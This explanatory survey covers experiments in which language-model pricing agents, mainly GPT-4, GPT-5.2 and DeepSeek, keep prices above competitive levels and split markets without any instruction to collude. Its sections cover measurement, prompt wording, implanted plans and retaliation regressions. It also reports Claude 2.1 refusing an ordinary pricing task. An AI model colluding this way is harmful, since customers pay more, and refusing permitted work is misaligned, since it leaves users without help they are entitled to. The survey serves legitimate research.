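# Experiments on spontaneous collusion among language-model agents in markets and games

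## What counts as collusion between language-model agents, and how is it measured?

Firms collude when they hold back from competing, usually by keeping prices high or leaving parts of a market to one another, and so earn more at their customers' expense. Software now sets many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of 1,600 top products on Amazon by 2015. The newest pricing programs are language-model agents, which repeatedly call a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to choose actions such as prices or bids, and give it past results and its own notes. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted generative-AI pricing tools, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and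 Shorrer, 2024).

Since 2024, researchers have put language-model agents into simulated markets, auctions and negotiation games and told them to maximise profit. Prices often stayed high without any instruction to keep them high. Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition, and the literature uses at least two.

### Definitions

In explicit collusion, rivals exchange messages and agree on a price or on who gets which customers. The collusion is still explicit if they use algorithms to carry out the agreement. In a British case that Bichler and colleagues mention, online poster retailers formed an ordinary cartel and used simple pricing software to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

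Tacit collusion involves no agreement. Each firm reacts only to what the others do. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may never have spoken, but each has noticed that the other matches any price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Pricing software may already produce something similar. Bichler and colleagues report a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors (2024), in which margins rose by 28% in local two-station markets once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change where a station had no local rival. Tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions because competition law applies mostly to agreements.

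Collusion is spontaneous when no instruction asks for it or suggests it. The term describes where the collusion came from, while "explicit" and "tacit" describe how the firms carry it out. Two agents that agree on a price floor over a chat channel, without being told to, have colluded explicitly and spontaneously. An agent whose operator wrote "never undercut the competition" may collude tacitly, but not spontaneously.

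Fish and colleagues use a broad definition of algorithmic collusion from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024). It covers any case in which learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. A supracompetitive price is one above the competitive benchmark. Abada and colleagues meant the definition to be provisional because they thought it was too early to define the term precisely.

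Many economists hold that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They use Harrington's 2018 definition, under which collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price high. Tran and Yu (2026) set the same requirement, which they call enforcement, in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* In their account, a cartel holds only if a member who cheats meets a response strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

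The difference between the two definitions matters. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak let simple learning programs choose how much to produce, and found that output was lower and prices were higher than the competitive benchmark. They called this collusion. But the effect was even larger when the programs had no memory of past rounds and were set to maximize only the current round's profit, and a program with no memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn which choices were most profitable. Such a failure is a poor basis for a cartel case, since a firm that noticed the problem would replace the software.

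Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue instead for measuring outcomes, because high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. Tran and Yu reply, in effect, that the remedy depends on the cause, because breaking up an enforced cartel requires different measures from correcting agents that misread their market. The dispute is unresolved for language-model agents, so it is best to keep both definitions in mind when reading any result.

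### The pricing game

Most of the pricing experiments use one small model of a market. Two firms each sell one product. In every round both choose a price at the same moment, customers buy, and each firm then sees what happened. In the oldest version of this game, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883, the products are identical and the cheaper firm takes every customer, which drives the price down to cost. Real customers are stickier than that. The experiments therefore use "logit" demand, in which customers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller:

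$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quantity that firm $i$ sells, as a share of all potential customers, $p_i$ is its price, and $a_i$ is the quality of its product. The number of firms is $n$, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to customers. Customers hardly react to a price cut when $\mu$ is large, but when it is close to zero the products are near-perfect substitutes and a tiny cut captures almost everyone. The formula gives each option, including buying nothing, a score for attractiveness, and a firm's share is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

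Profit is the margin on each unit times the number of units, with $c_i$ as the cost of making one:

$$\pi_i = (p_i - c_i)\, q_i$$

Calvano and colleagues set $n = 2$, $a_i = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $\mu = 0.25$ and $c_i = 1$, and later experimenters have mostly kept these values to keep results comparable. Fish and colleagues made two cosmetic changes for the language model. They multiplied quantities by 100, since "80.4 units sold" reads more naturally than "0.804 units sold". They also varied the currency unit, because a language model may not treat a price of 1.5 and a price of 15 alike.

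The two benchmarks are the Nash price and the monopoly price. The Nash price is the competitive benchmark, at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. With the values above, it is about 1.47. This is well above the unit cost of 1 because the products differ a little, which leaves each firm a margin even under hard competition. A price above cost is therefore no evidence of collusion. The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximises the two firms' joint profit, as if one owner controlled both.

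By these formulas, each firm serves about 47% of potential customers at the Nash price and earns 0.223 per round. At the monopoly price, each serves about 36% and earns 0.337, about 50% more, while the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

### The price index and the profit index

A raw price of 1.70 means little to someone who does not have the benchmarks in mind, so researchers convert it into an index:

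$$\text{price index} = \frac{p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}}$$

where $p^N$ is the Nash price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. For a price of 1.70 it is (1.70 − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47), or about 0.51: the firms have gone roughly half the way from competition to monopoly. The profit index has the same form, with profits in place of prices. Calvano and colleagues call it the average profit gain and write it as Δ.

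The price and profit indices can differ. If both firms charge 1.70, each earns about 0.304, which gives a profit index of 0.71 but a price index of 0.51. Profit rises quickly as prices move above the Nash level and then flattens out near the monopoly price, so firms can gain most of the extra profit of a cartel without charging the full cartel price. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. If both firms charge 2.50, the price index is about 2.3 but the profit index is about −0.55, because so many customers have left that both firms would earn more by competing. A very high price index may therefore be a sign that the agents price badly, so the profit index is worth checking before drawing any conclusion.

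Some papers, such as the one by Keppo and colleagues, instead report prices as a percentage above the competitive level. In the market with benchmarks of 1.47 and 1.92, the full monopoly price is only about 31% above the competitive price, so a rise that sounds modest can bring prices close to the monopoly level. An index also has the advantage of being unaffected by a change of currency. Tran and Yu point out that multiplying every cost, quality and price by ten scales the Nash and monopoly prices by the same factor, so the index of any equilibrium stays the same.

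Both indices measure where an outcome falls between two benchmarks, not whether the agents enforce it. Two agents that keep the price at 1.70 by punishing every cut get the same score as two that each charge 1.70 out of habit.

### Why high prices can last

In a single round, high prices are not stable. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. If one firm cuts its price to about 1.66, its most profitable response, it wins enough customers to earn 0.412, while the other firm's profit falls to about 0.20. Both firms can see this, so neither has a reason to keep its price at 1.92.

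Repetition changes the sums, because the other firm can answer tomorrow. The simplest possible answer is what game theorists call a grim trigger: charge the monopoly price as long as everybody else does, and after any deviation (here, a price cut to win the rival's customers) charge the Nash price for ever. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it stands for patience. A firm that keeps to the high price earns $\pi^M$ in every round, which is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in all. A firm that cheats earns the larger $\pi^D$ once and the Nash profit $\pi^N$ ever after. Keeping to the high price is the better choice if

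$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N}$$

With the profits just given, the right-hand side is (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4, the same threshold that Calvano and colleagues give for their market. Their programs had a discount factor of 0.95. At that value, colluding earns a total discounted profit of about 6.75 and cheating earns about 4.65, so the threat of punishment is more than enough to keep prices high.

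The general result behind this arithmetic is the folk theorem, which holds that when players are patient enough, a repeated game has a wide range of equilibria, many of them better for the players than the single-round one. Charging the Nash price in every round is also an equilibrium. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium a particular pair of firms will reach, or explain how they would reach it without communicating, which is a large part of why people run experiments.

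Sustaining a high price depends on the sellers' patience and on how well they can observe each other's prices, because a firm can only punish a price cut that it notices. In the model of Keppo and colleagues, a seller with poor access to its rival's prices cannot reliably detect a deviation, so its threat to retaliate is not credible, and both sellers must be more patient to sustain the high price. The model also predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when one seller puts most weight on current profit, even if the other is very patient, because the impatient seller has more reason to cheat.

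### What the Q-learning studies had shown by 2020

Before language models, the standard subject for these experiments was Q-learning, an older method that builds a table of action values by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues gave each program 15 possible prices and a memory of one round. Two firms with 15 prices each make 225 possible situations, and with 15 possible replies to each situation the table has 3,375 cells. After every round the program corrects a single cell:

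$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

After choosing price $a$ in situation $s$, the program adds the profit $\pi$ to the discounted value of the best move in the next situation, $s'$. It then blends this sum with its old estimate of the value of choosing $a$ in $s$ to get the new one. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the sum gets. The program picks prices at random at first and does so less often over time.

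These programs started with no information about the market or each other, yet they settled on a profit index between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings. The paper became influential for its next step, in which the experimenters took pairs that had settled down, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on as they had learned to. The other program responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their original level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases. The high prices therefore met both the strict and the broad definitions of collusion.

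In control runs, most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for nearly 0.12 of that. Adding competitors reduced the extra profit but did not eliminate it. The index was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

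The 2020 paper's figures could all be correct and the danger still remote, because the programs learned slowly and what they learned was specific to their partner. At typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Even at a few minutes per round, that would take several years of pricing, much of it close to random and at the firm's expense. When the experimenters matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before it recovered. Bichler and colleagues later listed studies in which collusion broke down once the programs moved from their training environment to another market, or failed to appear when the programs explored enough. They added that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing at all.

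That reassurance mostly does not apply to language models. Fish and colleagues observe that a language model has already been trained on a large body of text, so it needs no further training in the market and can handle a wide variety of settings. Their experiments lasted 300 rounds, which was long enough for prices to rise above the Nash level.

### One round of a language-model agent

A language model has no table of values and, between one call and the next, no memory either. The experimenter has to build the continuity from outside by sending the model a fresh text in every round. In the design of Fish and colleagues, which others have copied and adapted, a round goes like this:

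1. The text opens with the agent's instructions, in plain language. The top priority is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run".
2. It gives the cost of making one unit, along with a remark meant to discourage absurdly high prices.
3. It lists the market history for up to the last 100 rounds: both firms' prices, and the agent's own sales and profit.
4. It includes the plans and insights that the model wrote down for itself in the round before.
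5. The model writes out its reasoning, then new plans and insights, then a price.

A program collects the two prices, calculates demand and profit from the formulas above, adds the results to each agent's history, and starts the next round. Neither agent is given the demand formula or told that its competitor is a computer, let alone one that runs on the same model. Only prices pass between them. Details vary by study. Tran and Yu's version shows the last 30 rounds and allows a note of at most 60 words.

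An experimenter sets a Q-learning program's patience with a discount factor, such as 0.95 or 0.35. A language-model agent usually gets only a phrase such as "in the long run", and it may not act on it. Keppo and colleagues checked whether their agents responded to such instructions before testing anything else. They wrote different time horizons into the prompts of agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and found that pairs with short horizons priced competitively while patient pairs did not.

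The prompt's wording also affects whether collusion counts as spontaneous. The instructions that Fish and colleagues wrote do not mention cooperation, recommend retaliating against a low price, or warn against price wars, which is about as neutral as a prompt can be. But while a Q-learning program starts with no information about markets, a language model was probably trained on textbook chapters on oligopoly, as Keppo and colleagues note, and can draw on them unprompted. Calling an agent's high prices "spontaneous" therefore means that nobody asked it to keep them high, and leaves open where it got the idea.

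## Do pricing agents that cannot communicate keep prices high?

Researchers designed most later experiments either to copy the one by Fish and colleagues or to dispute it. Fish and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024 and have extended it several times since. The August 2026 version of their paper includes a repeat with GPT-5.2.

### Finding a model that can price

High prices are weak evidence of collusion if the agent setting them is bad at pricing. Fish and colleagues therefore first tested each of five language models as the only seller in a market, where a competent agent should find the most profitable price and keep charging it.

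Only GPT-4 found the right price. It did so within 100 rounds in all three of its runs, and after that it captured 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of rounds. Claude Instant settled on a price in every run, but never the right one. GPT-3.5 settled once, also on a wrong price, and Llama 2 never produced an answer in the required format. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, saying in one that it was not comfortable giving advice that "could potentially manipulate prices".

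In the same single-seller market, GPT-4 found the right price in all 12 runs when it could read the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. When the experimenters erased both between rounds, it succeeded in 6 of 12 runs.

### What the agents knew

Each GPT-4 agent in the two-firm market saw its rival's past prices, but not its rival's cost, sales or profit. The agent was not told how many rounds there would be, so it could not plan to cut its price in the last round, when doing so would have no consequences.

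To discourage absurd prices, Fish and colleagues falsely told the agents that no customer would pay more than a certain amount, which was $4.51 in the markets with a unit cost of $1. That is about 2.3 times the monopoly price, too far above it to work as a hint. Their queries also did not feed into the model's training, so the agents could not influence each other through training.

The paper includes a sample prompt showing the information one agent had in the tenth round of a market. The agent had opened at $1.50, against its rival's $3.75, and sold 88 units. The two prices fluctuated over the next rounds and then converged, from $2.15 and $2.00 in round 6 to $1.95 and $1.90 in round 7, $1.85 for both in round 8, and $1.80 for both in round 9. The agent earned 32.66 in round 9, compared with a Nash profit of 22.29 and a monopoly profit of 33.75 (with quantities multiplied by 100). After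 nine rounds, two agents that had never communicated were therefore very close to the profit of a full cartel. Yet the agent wrote in its notes that it planned to stay $0.25 to $0.50 below its rival, so the two were far from a settled understanding.

### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions. Both open with the same text, which makes long-run profit the top priority, and both ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in what follows:

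- The profit prompt (P1 in the paper) repeats that profit is the goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting prompt (P2) allows "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data, and points out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

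Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, seven at each of three currency scales, with both firms using the same prompt. They averaged prices and profits over the last 50 rounds, after the early experimenting had died down.

Prices ended above the Nash level under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, which gives a price index of about 0.48, and the average profit was 28.6, which gives a profit index of about 0.55. So even agents reminded that low prices sell more ended up with prices and profits about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profit prompt produced much higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. If the prompts made no difference, a price gap that large would arise in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments. The evidence for a gap in profits is weaker (p < 0.05).

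Both prompts already make profit the top priority, so it is not obvious why a reminder about profit would have this effect. One possible explanation is that the undercutting prompt includes a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out. Earlier work on Q-learning had found that telling programs how demand slopes can change the outcome substantially. In September 2025, Fish and colleagues tested this explanation by asking fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Agents with either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 tries. GPT-4 already had this information, so the sentence in the undercutting prompt cannot have worked by supplying it.

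That leaves emphasis. The agents' written plans from the 42 runs come to 88,419 sentences, and Fish and colleagues sorted these by meaning into 20 groups, using a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences lie close together. The group most typical of the undercutting prompt was about continuing to undercut the competitor. The one most typical of the profit prompt was about keeping the price within a range that had proved profitable. An agent that reads a warning against undermining profit seems to treat a price cut as a risk, and an agent that has just read about extra sales seems to treat the same cut as an experiment worth running. (Another group consisted of plans to reduce production costs, which the agents had no means of doing.)

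The comparison is weak because the two prompts differ in several ways at once. The remark about lower prices, the permission to be aggressive and the advice not to settle early could each have lowered prices, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It does show that a firm could raise its prices substantially with an instruction that no lawyer would object to. Asking the model whether it would help sellers collude would not reveal the problem either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024, it answered, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel."

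Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with the same prompts and number of runs on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again led to significantly higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower than in the earlier comparison. 76% of the runs with the profit prompt ended above the Nash price, against 29% of those with the undercutting prompt, whose average price was slightly below it. The earlier finding that both prompts lead to high prices therefore did not hold for this model.

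### Testing whether the written plans matter

An agent that avoids price cuts because it expects its rival to retaliate may say so in its plans. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences containing "price war" or "pricing war" in the agents' plans. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

On its own this is weak evidence. The sentences make up less than 0.3% of the total, and a language model can write down reasons that have little to do with what it then does. To find out whether such a sentence changes the price, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation, which takes advantage of the fact that an experimenter can rewind a simulated market:

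1. They took a finished run and reset it to the start of an early round, somewhere from round 2 to round 13, with the market history intact.
2. They deleted the agent's plan and put in its place a single sentence about avoiding price wars. One of the three sentences they used advised the agent to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
3. They emptied the agent's file of insights, in case something there contradicted the new plan.
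4. They had the model choose a price as usual.
5. They compared this price with the one that the agent had set in the same round of the original run.

Fish and colleagues tested three implanted sentences across 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 rounds, for a total of 3,024 observations. Prices were 0.039 higher on average after the implant. They put this at about 5% of the monopoly markup, which is the gap between the monopoly price and cost. The increase is nearly 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

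The earlier test both replaced the plan and emptied the insights file, so the deletion could in principle have caused the rise in prices. A test in the opposite direction makes that unlikely. Fish and colleagues used the same runs and rounds and again emptied the insights, but implanted four sentences in favour of undercutting, such as advice to test prices marginally below the competitor's. Prices fell by 0.038 on average over 4,032 observations. The deletion was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

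The results look different for the two prompts:

| Prompt in the original run | Change after "avoid a price war" | Change after "undercut" | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit prompt | +0.020 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
| Undercutting prompt | +0.058 | −0.025 | 0.083 |

The gap in the last column is similar in both rows, so the implanted text moved both kinds of agent's prices by about the same amount. But their starting prices differed. Agents with the profit prompt were already pricing close to the level produced by the price-war sentence, and agents with the undercutting prompt were already close to the level produced by the undercutting sentences. Fish and colleagues call this a predisposition, meaning that the profit prompt makes an agent price as if it were worried about a price war, even though it rarely writes that worry down.

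This is good evidence that the text of the plan affects the price, but weaker evidence about why prices were still high at the end of the runs. The test measures one price in one early round, and nobody followed the implanted markets to round 300 to see whether the difference lasted. The observations also come from only 42 runs, and those from the same run are not independent. The test used only GPT-4, because Garra could not afford to repeat it with other models.

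Nobody knows why GPT-4 leans towards avoiding price wars, since researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's output to particular training documents. Fish and colleagues mention the possibility that models pick up this behaviour from public writing about antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own. If so, each new case against a pricing algorithm would add to the material that later models learn from.

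### Do the agents react to each other's prices?

The strict definition of collusion requires that a price cut brings a costly response. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of this in the prices themselves, with a regression that predicts a firm's price from both firms' prices in the round before:

$$p_{i,r}^{t} = \alpha_{i,r} + \gamma\, p_{i,r}^{t-1} + \lambda\, p_{-i,r}^{t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,r}^{t}$$

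Here $p_{i,r}^{t}$ is the price of firm $i$ in round $t$ of run $r$, and $p_{-i,r}^{t-1}$ is its rival's price one round earlier. The term $\alpha_{i,r}$ absorbs the firm's usual price level in that run, so that the regression picks up movements around the level and ignores differences between runs. The error $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how sticky a firm's own price is, and $\lambda$ measures how far it follows its rival. (The paper writes $\delta$ for $\lambda$, but $\delta$ is also the usual symbol for the discount factor.)

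The regression uses only rounds 101 to 300, when every agent could see a full 100 rounds of history. Splitting these rounds into separate pairs gives 100 pairs per run and 2,100 observations for each prompt. Garra ran the same regression on the DeepSeek markets.

| Study and model | Prompt | Own last price (γ) | Rival's last price (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 | Profit | 0.484 | 0.103 |
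| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 | Undercutting | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting | 0.829 | 0.165 |

When a GPT-4 agent with the profit prompt sees its rival cut its price by 10 cents, it lowers its own next price by about 1 cent on average, and about half of that reduction remains a round later. With the undercutting prompt, the response is a fifth of a cent, only marginally distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues read the pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is stronger and lasts longer under the profit prompt, which produced the higher prices.

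The regression is consistent with agents deterring price cuts by retaliating, but it doesn't establish that they do, partly because the average response is too small to deter anybody. A firm that cuts from the monopoly price to 1.66 for one round, and then goes back up, gains 7.5 in that round. With a coefficient of 0.103, the rival's next price falls by less than 3 cents, and the fall then shrinks by about half each round. By the demand formula, this costs the firm that cut about 2.6 in total, roughly a third of what it gained. The agents may respond far more sharply to a large cut than to the small price movements that make up most of the data, but a regression on those movements would hardly show it.

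The coefficient can also be positive without any punishment. When a rival cuts its price, a firm loses some customers, and the price that would earn it the most in the current round falls. A firm that ignores the future would therefore cut its price too. Tran and Yu showed this by instructing agents based on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, to count only the current round's profit. Those agents had no reason to punish a rival, yet the regression gave a coefficient of 0.21, twice that of GPT-4.

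The DeepSeek results raise a further doubt. The profit prompt led to higher prices there too, but agents responded more strongly to their rival under the undercutting prompt. If steeper punishment kept prices high, the prompt with the higher prices should also have produced the stronger response. The comparison is imperfect because the DeepSeek agents settled on their prices sooner than GPT-4 did, leaving little movement to measure by round 101. Still, the size of this coefficient seems a poor guide to how collusive a market is. To show that a rival would punish a price cut, an experimenter has to force one and observe the response, as Calvano and colleagues did with their Q-learning programs.

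### Noise, unequal products and mixed prompts

The basic market is unusually simple because demand never changes, the products are equally good, and both firms run the same agent with the same instructions. Fish and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time and also applied the design to auctions.

The first variation added noise to demand, which in theory makes tacit collusion harder because a firm that sells less than expected cannot be sure whether its rival or the market is to blame. The researchers randomly varied the appeal of buying nothing from round to round and warned the agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In 21 runs with each of the two prompts, prices and profits stayed above the Nash level, and the profit prompt again led to higher prices. This was a mild test because the random changes were small and each agent could still see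 its rival's exact price, so it could tell a price cut from weak demand.

To test unequal products, the researchers raised the quality of one firm's product from 2 to 2.75 and ran 12 markets per prompt. Unequal firms have to arrive at two different prices, without the obvious common price that symmetric firms can settle on. Both firms still stayed above their respective Nash prices, and the one with the better product charged and earned more. The difference between the prompts was in the same direction as before but only marginally significant with so few runs.

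In 21 mixed-market runs, one firm had the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. Both still priced above the Nash level. The agent with the undercutting prompt earned more because it priced just below a high-priced rival and took some of the rival's customers. The profit-prompt agent responded by charging less than it would have against a copy of itself.

Fish and colleagues compared two sellers within one market, so the profit prompt's loss to the other prompt doesn't show that firms would abandon it. A firm choosing its instructions would want to know whether, against a rival with the profit prompt, it would earn more by undercutting or by using the profit prompt too. Either is possible, because two profit-prompt agents each earn close to the monopoly profit. Fish and colleagues also point out that competing firms might end up with the same instructions without choosing to.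 In January 2024 OpenAI opened a store where users share customised versions of ChatGPT, and several of these already offered help with pricing.

### Telling the agents to prefer early profit

High prices depend on patient sellers, so Fish and colleagues, at the suggestion of the economist Joseph Harrington, tried to make their agents less patient by rewording the undercutting prompt. The new prompt told the agent to maximise profit over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later".

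The new prompt, which included a sentence playing down the future, made almost no difference to prices or profits. In 12 runs in March and April 2025, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original undercutting prompt, and the average profit was 28.3, compared with 28.6. Unexpectedly, plans written under the new prompt were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about a price war as those written under the old one. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, makes the model write more about it, much as people told not to think of something find it hard to think of anything else.

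A simpler explanation for the unchanged prices is that the instruction did not require impatience. Almost every firm prefers profit sooner, including one with a discount factor of 0.9, far above the threshold of about 0.4 for this market. An agent could therefore follow the new sentence and still have good reason to avoid a price war. Keppo and colleagues did bring prices down by stating short horizons explicitly in their prompts, although they used a different model. The result is best read as a warning about vague wording, since a firm that added a sentence like this one to keep its agent competitive would have seen no effect.

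### The repeat with GPT-5.2

By early 2026 GPT-4 was an old model, and its high prices might have been peculiar to its generation. That February, Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and set the model to reason at length before answering. They again did 21 runs of 300 rounds.

The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. The two indices are

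$$\text{price index} = \frac{1.79 - 1.47}{1.92 - 1.47} \approx 0.71, \qquad \text{profit index} = \frac{27.19 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.43$$

Both indices are well above zero, so the newer model also keeps prices high without being told to. But the profit index is oddly the lower of the two, when it should be the higher one at a price between the two benchmarks. If both firms had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run, each would have earned about 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. They actually earned less than half of that extra profit.

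The likely explanation is that few of the markets looked like the average. Suppose both firms in one market charge 1.48, almost the Nash price, and both firms in another charge 2.10, well above the monopoly price. The average price is 1.79. The firms in the first market earn about 22.6 and those in the second about 31.5, for an average of 27.05, very close to what GPT-5.2 earned. A pair of firms also loses profit when their prices differ or keep changing.

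The medians support this. The median price was 1.72, lower than the mean, as happens when a few very high values pull the mean up. The median profit was 29.19, higher than the mean. Computed from the medians, the price index is about 0.56, close to the profit index of about 0.60, which puts the typical GPT-5.2 market a little over halfway between competition and monopoly. The price index of 0.71, computed from the means, therefore overstates how well the agents colluded, if they were colluding, and the profit index of 0.43 understates how close a typical pair came to monopoly profit.

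Tran and Yu found the same unevenness when they re-ran the protocol with GPT-5.2 in eight shorter markets of 100 rounds. Two markets reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, and the rest were lopsided, low or still falling at the end. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, which was not a significant difference. The ratio in the runs by Fish and colleagues was 1.22, well within the smaller study's margin of error.

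## Do agents divide markets between themselves?

Sellers can also avoid competing through market division, in which each leaves some products, customers or territories to the other and can then charge its own customers more. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which discusses American antitrust law, calls agreements to do this a "classic example" of conduct that is illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn it without considering justifications.

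The pricing game can't show market division because each firm sells only one product. Researchers have therefore used a game with several products, in which firms choose how much to produce.

### Competing in quantities

In the model Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Economists use the model for crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity, where the product is the same whoever makes it.

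Suppose two firms can each make two products. The price of each product is 10 minus the total quantity of it that the firms produce, and every unit costs 1 to make. If its rival makes $q_2$ units of a product, a firm that makes $q_1$ units earns

$$(10 - q_1 - q_2 - 1)\,q_1$$

Firm 1's profit on a product is highest at $q_1 = (9 - q_2)/2$. In the Nash outcome, both firms follow this rule, so each makes 3 units of each product, the price is 4, and each firm earns 9 per product, or 18 in all.

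If each firm instead makes only one product, different from the other's, it faces no rival. Its best quantity is then 4.5, which sells at a price of 5.5 and earns a profit of 20.25. Both firms earn more than when they competed, and customers pay 5.5 instead of 4.

Each firm still has an incentive to sell the other's product. It gains most by selling 2.25 units, which lowers that product's price to 3.25 and adds about 5.06 to its profit for that round. The other firm's profit falls by half.

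| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms make both products | 4 | 18 |
| Each firm makes one product | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| One firm enters the other's product | 3.25 in that product, 5.5 in the other | 25.31 for the entrant, 10.13 for its rival |

If the firms would respond to entry by competing in both products forever, the grim-trigger formula from the pricing game gives a required discount factor of (25.31 − 20.25) / (25.31 − 18), or about 0.69, compared with about 0.4 in that game. Each firm could also earn 20.25 if both made 2.25 units of each product, but a division is easier to police because any sale of the other firm's product is a breach.

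### The first demonstration

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to put language-model agents into a Cournot game with several products. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the results presented in detail come from GPT-4o.

Two firms made two products, A and B. The price of each was 100 minus half the total quantity. Firm 1 could make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while firm 2 had the opposite costs. Neither could make more than 100 units in total per round. The market ran for 50 rounds. The agents did not know this number and could not send each other messages.

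The agents had the same kind of memory as those of Fish and colleagues, but with a market history of only 30 rounds. Each agent's history included its own quantities, market shares and profits. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise profit, but not the rival's profit or the number of rivals.

Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's output across products divided by its mean. With two products this reduces to

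$$CV = \frac{|q_A - q_B|}{q_A + q_B}$$

A firm that makes equal amounts of both products scores 0, and a firm that makes only one scores 1. In this market, the score at the Nash equilibrium is already about 0.27, because each firm makes more of the product that costs it less to make.

The agents specialised far beyond the Nash level, and did so almost immediately. The CV was significantly above that level in all ten runs with unequal costs, and it reached 1 in a run that the paper presents as representative. In eight of the ten runs, the agents settled on about 80 units of the cheaper product and 5 of the more expensive one, and then rarely tried other quantities.

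Lin and colleagues call this collusion because their definition includes tacit agreements to divide a market. They note that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission treat market division as illegal. But the per se rule against market division applies to agreements, and these agents had no channel for making one.

### Divided markets with low prices

The CV measures how a firm spreads its output but not what customers pay, which the demand formula gives. The table compares a run at exactly 80 and 5 units with the Nash outcome and with a full division in which each firm acts as a monopolist in its cheaper product. It also includes the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration equal to the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the HHI ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly.

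| | Nash outcome | Typical GPT-4o run | Full division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units from the low-cost firm | 46.7 | 80 | 60 |
| Units from the high-cost firm | 26.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Price | 63.3 | 57.5 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,438 | 1,800 |
| CV | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1 |
| HHI | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1 |

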